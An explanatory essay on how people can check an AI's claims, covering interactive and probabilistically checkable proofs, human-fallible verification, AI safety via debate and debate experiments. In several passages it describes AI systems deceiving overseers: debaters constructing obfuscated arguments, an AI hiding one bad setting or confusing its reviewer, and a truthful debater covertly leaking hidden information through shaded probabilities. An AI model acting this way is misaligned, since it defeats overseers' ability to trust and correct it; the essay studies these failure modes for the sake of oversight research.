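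Suppose the prover claims that 2 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number, squares it and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, she sends the prover the remainder of her square. If it lands tails, she doubles the square before taking the remainder. The prover therefore receives 1 or 4 after heads and 2 or 8 after tails, and if it can recognise squares, it can always tell her how the coin fell. Now suppose the prover falsely claims that 4 is not a square, so the verifier multiplies by 4 after tails. The prover then receives 1 or 4 with equal chances after either result, so it can only guess, however much computing power it has. Its chance of guessing all of ten tosses correctly is less than one in a thousand.

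### Claims beyond the verifier's reach

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. For example, a finished timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable exists. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long that takes.

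"No other schedule of gate settings does better in the simulator" is a PSPACE claim, because a computer could try the schedules one at a time and reuse the same memory. In 1987 it seemed doubtful that interaction would help much with claims like this. The course notes *Lecture Notes 22* list two discouraging results from that year, then two advances in December 1989. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had an interactive proof for problems that involve counting solutions on 13 December, and Adi Shamir had one for everything in PSPACE on 26 December. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that IP, the class of claims with interactive proofs, is exactly PSPACE.

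Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, explain Shamir's theorem through games. Questions in PSPACE are equivalent to questions about who wins a certain kind of two-player game. A clever opponent could test a player's claim to have a winning strategy by playing against her as well as possible. The theorem implies that an opponent who can only do some arithmetic and toss coins can test the claim just as well.

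The method restates the claim that no schedule does better as a claim that the number of better schedules is 0. That number is a sum with one term for every possible schedule, too many to add up. The verifier replaces the terms with a polynomial in many variables, which matches them when every variable is 0 or 1 and which she can also evaluate at other numbers. The prover sends her a formula for how the sum depends on one variable, and she checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. If the total is false, the prover can pass this check only by sending a wrong formula. The verifier then sets that variable to a random number from a large range. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a wrong formula is almost certainly wrong at this number too, and the prover has to defend a false claim with one variable fewer. They repeat these steps until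 no variables are left and the claim concerns a single value, which she can compute herself. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2015) compares this to a lawyer whose questions leave a lying witness fewer and fewer possible answers.

The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and an honest prover may need it for a claim like this one. An AI that found the best schedule through something like good judgment could be right and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions. The verifier would then have to reject a true claim, though she would still be safe from false ones. For more ordinary computations, there are protocols that keep the prover's work manageable as well as the verifier's.

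### Checking a product without redoing it

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much simpler test that needs no dialogue. It checks the product of two square matrices (tables of numbers). Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The product AB has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose an AI instead returns a table C with the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), where the last entry is wrong.

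The verifier tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of ones and zeros. She then compares A(Br) with Cr, so she doesn't have to multiply A by B. If r is (1, 1), Br is (2, 6) and A(Br) is (14, 30), but Cr is (14, 31), so she rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both products are (4, 10) and she misses the mistake. She catches it with two of the four possible lists.

A wrong product of any size passes the test at most half the time. Suppose she has tossed the coins for every column except one that contains a wrong entry. The last coin decides whether to include that column. Including it changes the difference between the two sides, in the wrong entry's row, by exactly the size of the error, so the two sides cannot agree in that row both with and without the column. At least one result of the last toss therefore exposes the mistake. The chance that a wrong product passes twenty independent tests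 is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

For tables with a thousand rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, while twenty tests take about 60 million. The course notes *Lecture 13* give the work for one test as proportional to n² for tables with n rows. The verifier never sees how the AI found the product, and the guarantee would be the same if the AI had used a method that no human understands. But she must toss the coins after she receives the answer, because an AI that knew r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column undetected.

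Most reviews of ordinary work give much weaker assurance. Suppose the engineer lists forty requirements for the flood plan and the plan violates one of them. If she checks k different requirements at random, her chance of finding the violation is k/40. Twenty checks give her a 50% chance, and she needs 38 for a 95% chance. If instead one of the plan's 19,200 gate settings is wrong, and she can recognise the error when she sees it, she has to check 18,240 settings for the same 95% chance.

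Spot checks work when mistakes are common. If a tenth of the settings were wrong, a sample of 29 would very probably include one. Walfish and Blumberg note that auditing a small sample assumes that errors are fairly frequent. That assumption is poor for an AI that plans better than its supervisors, and worse for one that is trying to hide a single bad setting.

### Proofs that spread their errors

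Freivalds' test works because a random sum mixes many entries, so one wrong entry affects half of the possible sums. Probabilistically checkable proofs do something similar for proofs in general, by having the prover rewrite a proof so that any mistake shows up almost everywhere in the new version.

Straight lines show how encoding a proof can spread one error across almost every entry. Suppose a proof consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. The prover takes the line whose height is 3 at 0 and 5 at 1, and writes down its height at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999, which gives 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. If the 5 should have been 6, the correct list would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on. Two different lines cross at most once, so the lists agree only in their first entry and differ in the other 999. Real constructions use polynomials in many variables instead of lines. The verifier looks at a few random places to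 test whether the prover's list comes from such a polynomial and whether the polynomial encodes a proof that obeys the rules.

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in this way without making it much longer. The time needed to check the new version grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, and they remark that even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm below 300. They had in mind proofs too long for one person to check, such as that of the four-colour theorem. They also imagined one reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers with untested hardware and unreliable software. As with Lean's kernel, people would have to trust only the checker. But the kernel has to go through the whole proof, while later versions of this result need only three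 randomly chosen bits per test. The theorem must also be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise a prover could offer a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker that reads so little would not detect the difference.

The rewritten proof may be far too long to send. But if the verifier only asks the prover for particular entries, the prover can invent each one to suit the question. One remedy uses cryptography to make the prover commit to the entire proof before it receives any questions. Babai and colleagues suggest also asking one of the questions to a second copy of the prover's program, kept separate from the first, and rejecting the proof if the answers differ.

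For a long time all this was only theory. Walfish and Blumberg estimated that a direct implementation would have taken longer than the age of the universe to produce proofs of even simple computations. By 2015 researchers had working systems, but the two called them "basically toys" because producing a proof still took several orders of magnitude more work than running the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes short cryptographic proofs of this general kind as already widely used. With such a proof, the flood engineer could confirm that a particular simulator, given particular inflows, produced the water levels the AI reported, without running the simulator again or trusting whoever had run it.

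### Convinced, with nothing learned

In the protocol about squares, a verifier who follows the rules already knows how each coin fell, so the prover's answers give her no new information, yet they convince her. Goldwasser and colleagues built a definition on this observation. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the claim is true, could have produced by herself everything she sees in it, or something she could not tell apart from it. This has to hold even if she cheats. In the simple version, she could send the number 42, which she had not made by squaring anything, and perhaps find out whether it is a square, so they designed a more careful version. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, calls it remarkable that the verifier can be convinced and yet learn only that the claim is true.

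*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, extended this to every claim in NP, assuming that secure encryption exists. In the best-known version, the prover claims to have coloured a map with only three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In each round, it randomly swaps the three colours and encrypts the colour of each country. The verifier picks a border at random, and the prover reveals the colours of the two countries on either side. If no such colouring exists, at least one border must fail the check, so on a map with forty borders she has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching the prover in each round. After 546 rounds, the chance that a false claim has gone undetected is below one in a million. She sees only random pairs of different colours, which she could have generated herself.

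She has excellent grounds to believe that the map can be coloured, but she could not colour it herself or say anything about how to do it. The same goes for theorems, because one can translate "this theorem has a formal proof of at most so many lines" into a question about colouring. In principle, an AI could have convinced mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis is true without showing them any of the proof's 17 million lines.

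The engineer could not convince anyone else by showing them her notes, since she could have made up identical ones. They would have to trust that she really chose the borders at random. Anyone can rerun a checker on the Riemann proof, but if a town flooded and she had to answer for it, the public would have only her word. Overseers have no reason to ask for zero knowledge, and most real checks teach the person making them something, but the example shows that even a very high degree of soundness doesn't guarantee understanding.

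### When the person checking also makes mistakes

The theory so far assumes a verifier who carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) instead models the verifier as a person who gets tired and makes mistakes, and the prover as a large language model (LLM) that sometimes gives a poor answer even when its claim is correct. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds before she has enough evidence.

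Three numbers describe each round. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly, and a the lowest chance that the AI answers adequately when the claim is true. She catches a false claim if she makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, so the chance that a false claim passes one round is at most

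1 − c(1 − q).

The chance that a false claim passes n rounds is at most the product of these n numbers. The chance that a true claim passes is at least the product of the n values of a × c. Suppose that in every round q is ½, as in Freivalds' test, c is 95% and a is 99%. After five rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 4%, and the chance of accepting a true one is at least 74%. After ten rounds, these bounds fall to 0.16% and 54%. More rounds give better protection against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

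The checker doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance. She can keep a running score that starts at 1 and, after each passed check, divide it by the upper bound on the chance that a false claim would have passed. If she accepts only when the score reaches 20, her chance of ever accepting a given false claim is at most 1 in 20, however the AI adapts its answers to her questions. This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair at best has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding twenty.

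Fatigue makes long reviews worse, because a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort has less for each check. Zhang and colleagues model c as a factor that rises with effort and expertise, multiplied by another that falls exponentially with the check's "cognitive load", meaning how much the reviewer must read and keep in mind. They compare two ways of reviewing a product of 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. The goal is to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

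| Review | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a right product, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One full multiplication, assumed load halved | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

The full multiplication would expose every error if the person made no mistakes, but she has only one attempt, and in the model she gets it wrong about 6% of the time. A mistake in one of five small tests does less harm, because the others may still catch the error. Four tests would be too few to meet the 5% target, and with six she would reject too many correct products. Using several small checks leaves her less effort for each and requires her to get all of them right, so they work better than one big check only when each is enough easier to make up for both disadvantages. Small checks may not help an expert,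 who may be able to do the big one reliably. The bottom row of the table shows how much the result depends on the assumed load, which nobody has measured.

Small checks are not much use if each has little chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, of which the organiser checks one at random in each round. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passes to reach a score of 20, but she has time for only 20 rounds. If she picks only one check in five at random and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better, though with a 10% error rate she would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere on the list.

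The paper reports only simulations, in which a second AI rather than a person acts as the verifier. They compare the accuracy of answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed with the accuracy of the rest. On 198 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond, the accepted, unchanged answers were 94% accurate and the rest 51% when Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a pair of GPT models, the figures were 98% and 63%. A pair of Gemini models showed no clear difference. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6% of the answers, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

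On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Haiku's approval was therefore no evidence that an answer was right, possibly because it could challenge only the parts it half understood. The verifier in a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, accepting 37% of wrong initial answers and 74% of right ones. None of these results tests the theorems, because the AI verifiers made no prescribed checks, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. Even so, Haiku's results on the harder questions are a reason to be cautious about relying on free-form questioning in place of checks with a known chance of finding errors.

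### What the guarantees take for granted

Like Lean's kernel, these protocols can only test a claim that is definitely true or false, so they could not settle whether a plan is wise. The verifier also has to know the chance that each check exposes an error in the particular claim being tested. Reviewers' past rate of catching mistakes is only an average, and an AI could steer towards the cases they tend to miss. The verifier also has to know the chance that a person carries out each check correctly for that claim. An AI could give a person accurate answers but present them so confusingly that the person makes more mistakes than usual.

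The bound also covers only a single review of a fixed claim. If the AI may revise a rejected plan and submit it again, each new plan is another chance for her to accept a false one. If she reviews twenty false plans, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that she accepts at least one is 64%.

Many decisions also depend partly on human judgment. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where each passage is correct if a competent person would judge it so. Shamir's theorem does not cover such cases because it applies only if every step of the computation has a mathematical description. If the verdict on the contract depends on every passage, a verifier facing one prover may have to consult a person about nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues show that the verifier needs far fewer judgments if the verdict is robust, meaning that it would stay the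 same if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong. In one of their protocols, the number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

They consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistake could change deserves little trust. That seems right for an overall grade, but less so for a flood plan, where one bad gate setting may flood the town. Asking several engineers about each setting and taking the majority answer would help only if they did not tend to make the same mistakes. For verdicts that are not robust, the main theoretical alternative is to have a second AI argue against the first.

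## What does the judge of an AI debate come to know?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on hard questions by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. A debate has four steps:

1. Both AIs receive a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The AIs take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
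3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave her the most true and useful information.
4. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so neither AI profits from helping the other.

Training over many debates reinforces whatever wins. The trained AI can then answer questions without a debate, but an engineer with a flood plan to sign could also hold a debate about that plan.

Suppose the engineer asks about the nearly full reservoir. One AI defends holding the water, and the other argues for releasing it. The defender says that released water would reach the town at the same time as the crest from the other tributary. The challenger replies that it would pass the town twelve hours before the crest. They now disagree only about how long water takes to travel from the dam to the town, and the defender can refer the engineer to the gauge records of an earlier flood. She can read those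 records herself, but the debate has not covered the other thirty-nine reservoirs.

The full case for an answer includes every argument, every reply to it, every reply to the reply, and so on. A debate follows one path through this tree. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on all the games that could follow. One game between two strong players is still evidence about that move, and a beginner can count the score. The comparison assumes that the debaters are about equally strong. It also depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will lose to its opponent, so both AIs do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as something to test in each setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that one can rely on the debaters being equally able or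 on one of them being truthful, so they look for protocols with a single prover.

To work out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program H whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If the defender makes one statement x and the challenger one reply y, the defender can force a win on question q when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

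Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can also grow as a fixed power of the question's size, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the same class that a verifier can settle with one prover, by Shamir's theorem. Chen and colleagues point out that the debate result, unlike Shamir's theorem, still holds when some steps depend on human judgment.

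One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose the defender claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and the challenger points to that half. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, the defender is left claiming something like "600,001 is prime", which the judge can refute by dividing by 19. With some addition and one division, she has rejected a count that she could hardly have made by hand.

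### One logic gate in a million

How little of a debate can a judge read and still get the right answer? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, answer this with a technique called cross-examination. They write a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. (An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.) The defender claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. The challenger either accepts the list or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then looks up three bits in the defender's list: the gate's output and its two inputs. If they fit together, the defender wins. (If the defender has written 1 for the final gate, the challenger can simply point to that.)

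For a circuit with s gates, the judge therefore reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. With a million gates, it takes 20 bits to name one of them, so she reads 23. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

The same technique shortens other debates. The defender can also write out the working that determines who won, and the challenger can attack it. The judge then checks a single step of what would have been her own reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading only a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information supplied for each length of question. They also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. The paper concludes that a question a million bits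 long needs only around 20 queries, however complex it is. That is a little optimistic, because the fixed multiple can be larger than one. If working out the winner takes a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge still needs to read at most 43 bits.

The judge's grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer are mostly facts about the debaters, and very few are about the river. Suppose the challenger names gate 734,211, an AND gate for which the defender has written 1 although one of its inputs is 0. The judge can see that this is wrong without knowing what the gate contributes or what the circuit is for. The error doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, since a careless debater could slip once and still get the right answer. She rejects the answer because a capable debater with a true claim would have written out a flawless computation. If the gate turns out to be correct, she has checked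 only one gate in a million, which is almost no evidence that the answer is right. Her main evidence is that the challenger wanted to win and could have found an error, but didn't.

Debating in words does not necessarily help the judge understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is. Even if she could follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred, the theorem would still hold. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and wonder whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. But even if every step is sound, the judge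 reaches a correct verdict on a proof she cannot explain.

The engineer learned more than this from the reservoir debate because the last dispute happened to concern the deciding fact. The rules do not encourage that, since a debater wins by exposing any one flaw. If the defender had misquoted a rainfall figure, the challenger could have won on that, and the engineer would have heard nothing about the two crests.

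### Flaws that neither debater can find

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a flaw if there is one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found remedies for several problems. For example, if a debater exploits an ambiguous word, the rules can let its opponent question a copy of that debater saved earlier, which does not know what was said later in the debate. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where.

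Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests can show whether a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. The honest debater runs one, reports that RSA-2048 has such factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two statements must be false. The honest debater cannot say which, because anyone who could always tell could factor the number, and much of cryptography relies on that being too hard. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every piece it has to defend will contain no factor.

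Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. They found no such clue in the physics debates. Suppose a dishonest challenger says that a sound argument with 1,000 steps must contain a mistake, but can't say where. An honest challenger might say exactly the same about an argument with one false step in 1,000. Spot checks fail here as they did for a single wrong gate setting, so the judge has to check nearly every step to tell the two arguments apart reliably, and the debate saves her no work. Asking how sure people are of each step is no better. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them are right.

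Such arguments are also easy to make. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues from that subclaim to its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions from which it can argue for almost anything, and it never needs to know which of these has happened.

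The honest side is at a disadvantage because experts rely on concepts and instincts that come from experience. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often entitled to be 90% confident even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI might know in this way that the reservoir should hold its water. Any argument the engineer could follow would then be a long reconstruction, and the AI might be no better than its opponent at finding a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

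### Two ways to change the rules

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gets rid of obfuscation by making the defender write out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

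In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender collects the trials and has to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Since people may disagree about whether a study has such a flaw, the defender estimates what share of people would see one, say three quarters. If the challenger thinks the estimate is wrong, it stops the debate and human raters look at that study. The defender wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

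This requires the final answer not to be too sensitive to small shifts in people's judgments. The paper measures the sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point for each judgment, the chance of the final "yes" must shift by less than K points. The number of human verdicts needed grows with K². (Even when K is 1, the formula in the protocol asks for about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, so its constants are presumably there for the sake of the proof.)

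The protocol also requires the complete argument to be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short. The debaters would then have to go back to splitting the argument and exploring only part of it, which is what made obfuscation possible.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer expect the challenger to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes, labels the estimate too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a person judges the subclaim, and the protocol compares the estimate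 with that judgment. Apart from an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the original question, the prover earns rewards only for errors whose direction it identified correctly.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, without using much more computing power than the prover, can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The number of subclaims in each split has to stay small, because the computing power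 required grows exponentially with that number.

An estimator can also use low probabilities against an honest prover, by casting a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The protocol accepts true arguments only if they satisfy a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most

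ρ × ε.

If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most do, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. When a prover repeatedly halves a long proof in which every step must be right, ρ is 2, but a proof of a million steps takes 20 splits. Training needs on the order of ρ to the power of the number of splits before the debates give a useful signal, and 2²⁰ is a little over a million, so nothing is gained over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep this protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

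An earlier version defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem, and three of its authors found and corrected both mistakes. In the July 2026 version, an honest estimator can still defeat false claims when stability fails, so the harm from instability is that the protocol rejects some true claims. For safety, this is better than accepting false ones. "The plan reduces the average damage over many floods" might be a stable claim, but "the town stays dry" probably isn't, for the same reason that it isn't robust.

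The guarantee also concerns averages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards push debaters towards correct answers over many questions, not that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. That may be enough for training, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) bases an argument for an AI's safety on this kind of training. But the engineer has one plan to sign. After one debate, she has given her opinion on one small subclaim and seen how close the estimator came to it, which alone tells her little about the plan.

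### What truthful debaters can still choose

A debater that says only true things still chooses which ones to say, in what order and with what emphasis. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater that has a second aim besides winning, and pursues it only in ways that leave it likely to win. In the doubly-efficient protocol that the paper studies, the judge overrules a stated probability only if it is off by more than a set margin. Within that margin, a defender can make all its probabilities slightly too high or slightly too low, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question that the judge was never asked to consider. Each probability discloses very little, but the total disclosed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

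As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for a consistent lean over several rounds, which limits the practice but gives the judge more work. They measure the information that someone could extract from the debate, which does not show that a human judge would notice the lean or change her mind because of it. Still, a debater writing ordinary prose has much more freedom than one that can only shade its figures. For example, an AI could defend a sound flood plan with true statements and leave the engineer convinced that the authority needs another dam.

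Debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge. Earlier theory mostly took this for granted, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the main problem. In its model, the debaters learn only from the judge's verdicts and never see the right answers. The paper proves that in some cases debaters who oppose each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate can after a fixed number of mistakes. This result is awkward for debate, which is supposed to work because the debaters oppose each other.

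Their result about fallible judges is more worrying. For any number d above 1, there are problems in which the best debaters make only d mistakes in total if the judge is always right. If she gets k debates wrong, the debaters' mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. If d is 10, five bad verdicts could lead to something like fifty wrong answers. In more ordinary kinds of online learning, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the error rate of the feedback, but here it may never do so. A judge who is nearly always right could therefore still train an AI that is often wrong, though these are worst cases and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them.

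### A novice between two experts

Epistemologists have studied the judge's position with human experts in place of AIs. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other when she cannot rely on any opinions of her own about the subject. Goldman points out that Burge's entitlement to believe what others tell us doesn't help her, because she cannot be entitled to believe both experts. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead.

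| Evidence for Goldman's novice | What the judge of an AI debate has |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against each other's | The debate |
| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other AIs, which may share the debaters' mistakes |
| Appraisals of the experts by others, including credentials | Evaluations of the model |
| The experts' interests and biases | Both AIs gain by winning, and either may have other aims |
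| The experts' track records | The model's past answers to questions that people could check |

Much of this evidence cannot help the judge choose between the debaters. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both to keep them equally strong, and two copies of a model have the same evaluations and the same record. Asking more copies adds little. Goldman similarly argues that when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their number gives a novice no further reason to agree with him. The judge has to rely mainly on the arguments, which are hard for a novice to use. Goldman calls many of an expert's statements esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and the novice cannot tell whether they are true.

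Goldman distinguishes two ways in which arguments can justify a layperson in accepting an expert's conclusion. With direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. With indirect argumentative justification, she infers from how the experts argue that one of them knows more. If one expert offers a rebuttal to everything the other says and the other never offers one back, the best explanation may be that the first has more expertise. She can then have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons, without having those reasons herself. Goldman offers this in reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind.

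The engineer who reads the gauge records has direct justification for a belief about how fast the water travels, and the judge of the circuit has direct justification for a belief about one gate. Each must infer everything else from how the debate went. They are somewhat better off than Goldman's novice, because a good protocol narrows the dispute to a statement the judge can check, and a fluent debater who is wrong about that statement loses. But the engineer can extend her justification to the whole plan only if the debaters were well matched and could find any serious flaw.

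A sceptic can reply that using these criteria well takes some of the expertise that the novice lacks. If she doesn't know what would count against a point, she may mistake a change of subject for a rebuttal. She also can't use a track record well unless she knows whether the old questions were like the new one. Goldman himself warns that quick and smooth replies may come from practice at debating rather than knowledge, and cites Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training by debate creates a similar incentive, since it rewards an AI for convincing the judge.

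The judge does not always need the debaters' own expertise. Someone could learn to spot evasions, or to ask whether two AIs share their training data, without learning to plan for forty reservoirs. Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with because the experts can't find the flaw either. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, while the dishonest one has an answer to every question, so a novice who followed Goldman's advice about rebuttals would side with the dishonest one.

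## How well do judges do in debate experiments?

The theory of debate assumes that the debaters are capable and that the judge gets the last small question right. Researchers have been testing real judges since 2022, at first with multiple-choice questions about short stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had success with AI debaters, and their judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

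In the successful experiments, the judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Software confirmed that the quotes were genuine. Debate was usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. As Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who believed everything it said would be right half the time.

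Hiding the story gives the judge an unusual handicap, because she can read and reason as well as anyone and lacks only facts that fit into a quotation. If the question is whether the captain knew about the leak, a debater can quote the sentence in which the mate tells him, and the judge needs nothing more. The flood engineer, by contrast, may have the data for all forty reservoirs and still be unable to work out which plan is better, and no quotation would change that. Success with hidden stories therefore shows that debate can get information to a judge, but is much weaker evidence that debate can make up for a lack of skill.

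Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap, with weaker AI models as judges and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. When the judge could not see the text, it did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when it was given the text. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had a small advantage over answering alone or none. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers concede that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the AI instead defended the answer it would have chosen itself, judges in consultancy were as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones, while judges in debate caught many more of the wrong ones.

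### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text and used human judges. They analysed answers from 507 people recruited online, each of whom took part in one of five versions of an experiment about scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

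In one example, a participant first said whether she thought anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between two statements about the 1970s, one saying that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and the other that it paid for exploratory research into them and lost interest when they proved unviable. She read three rounds of debate between the two positions, with at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. About half the debate group began with the wrong general belief. The debaters did not know what the judge believed.

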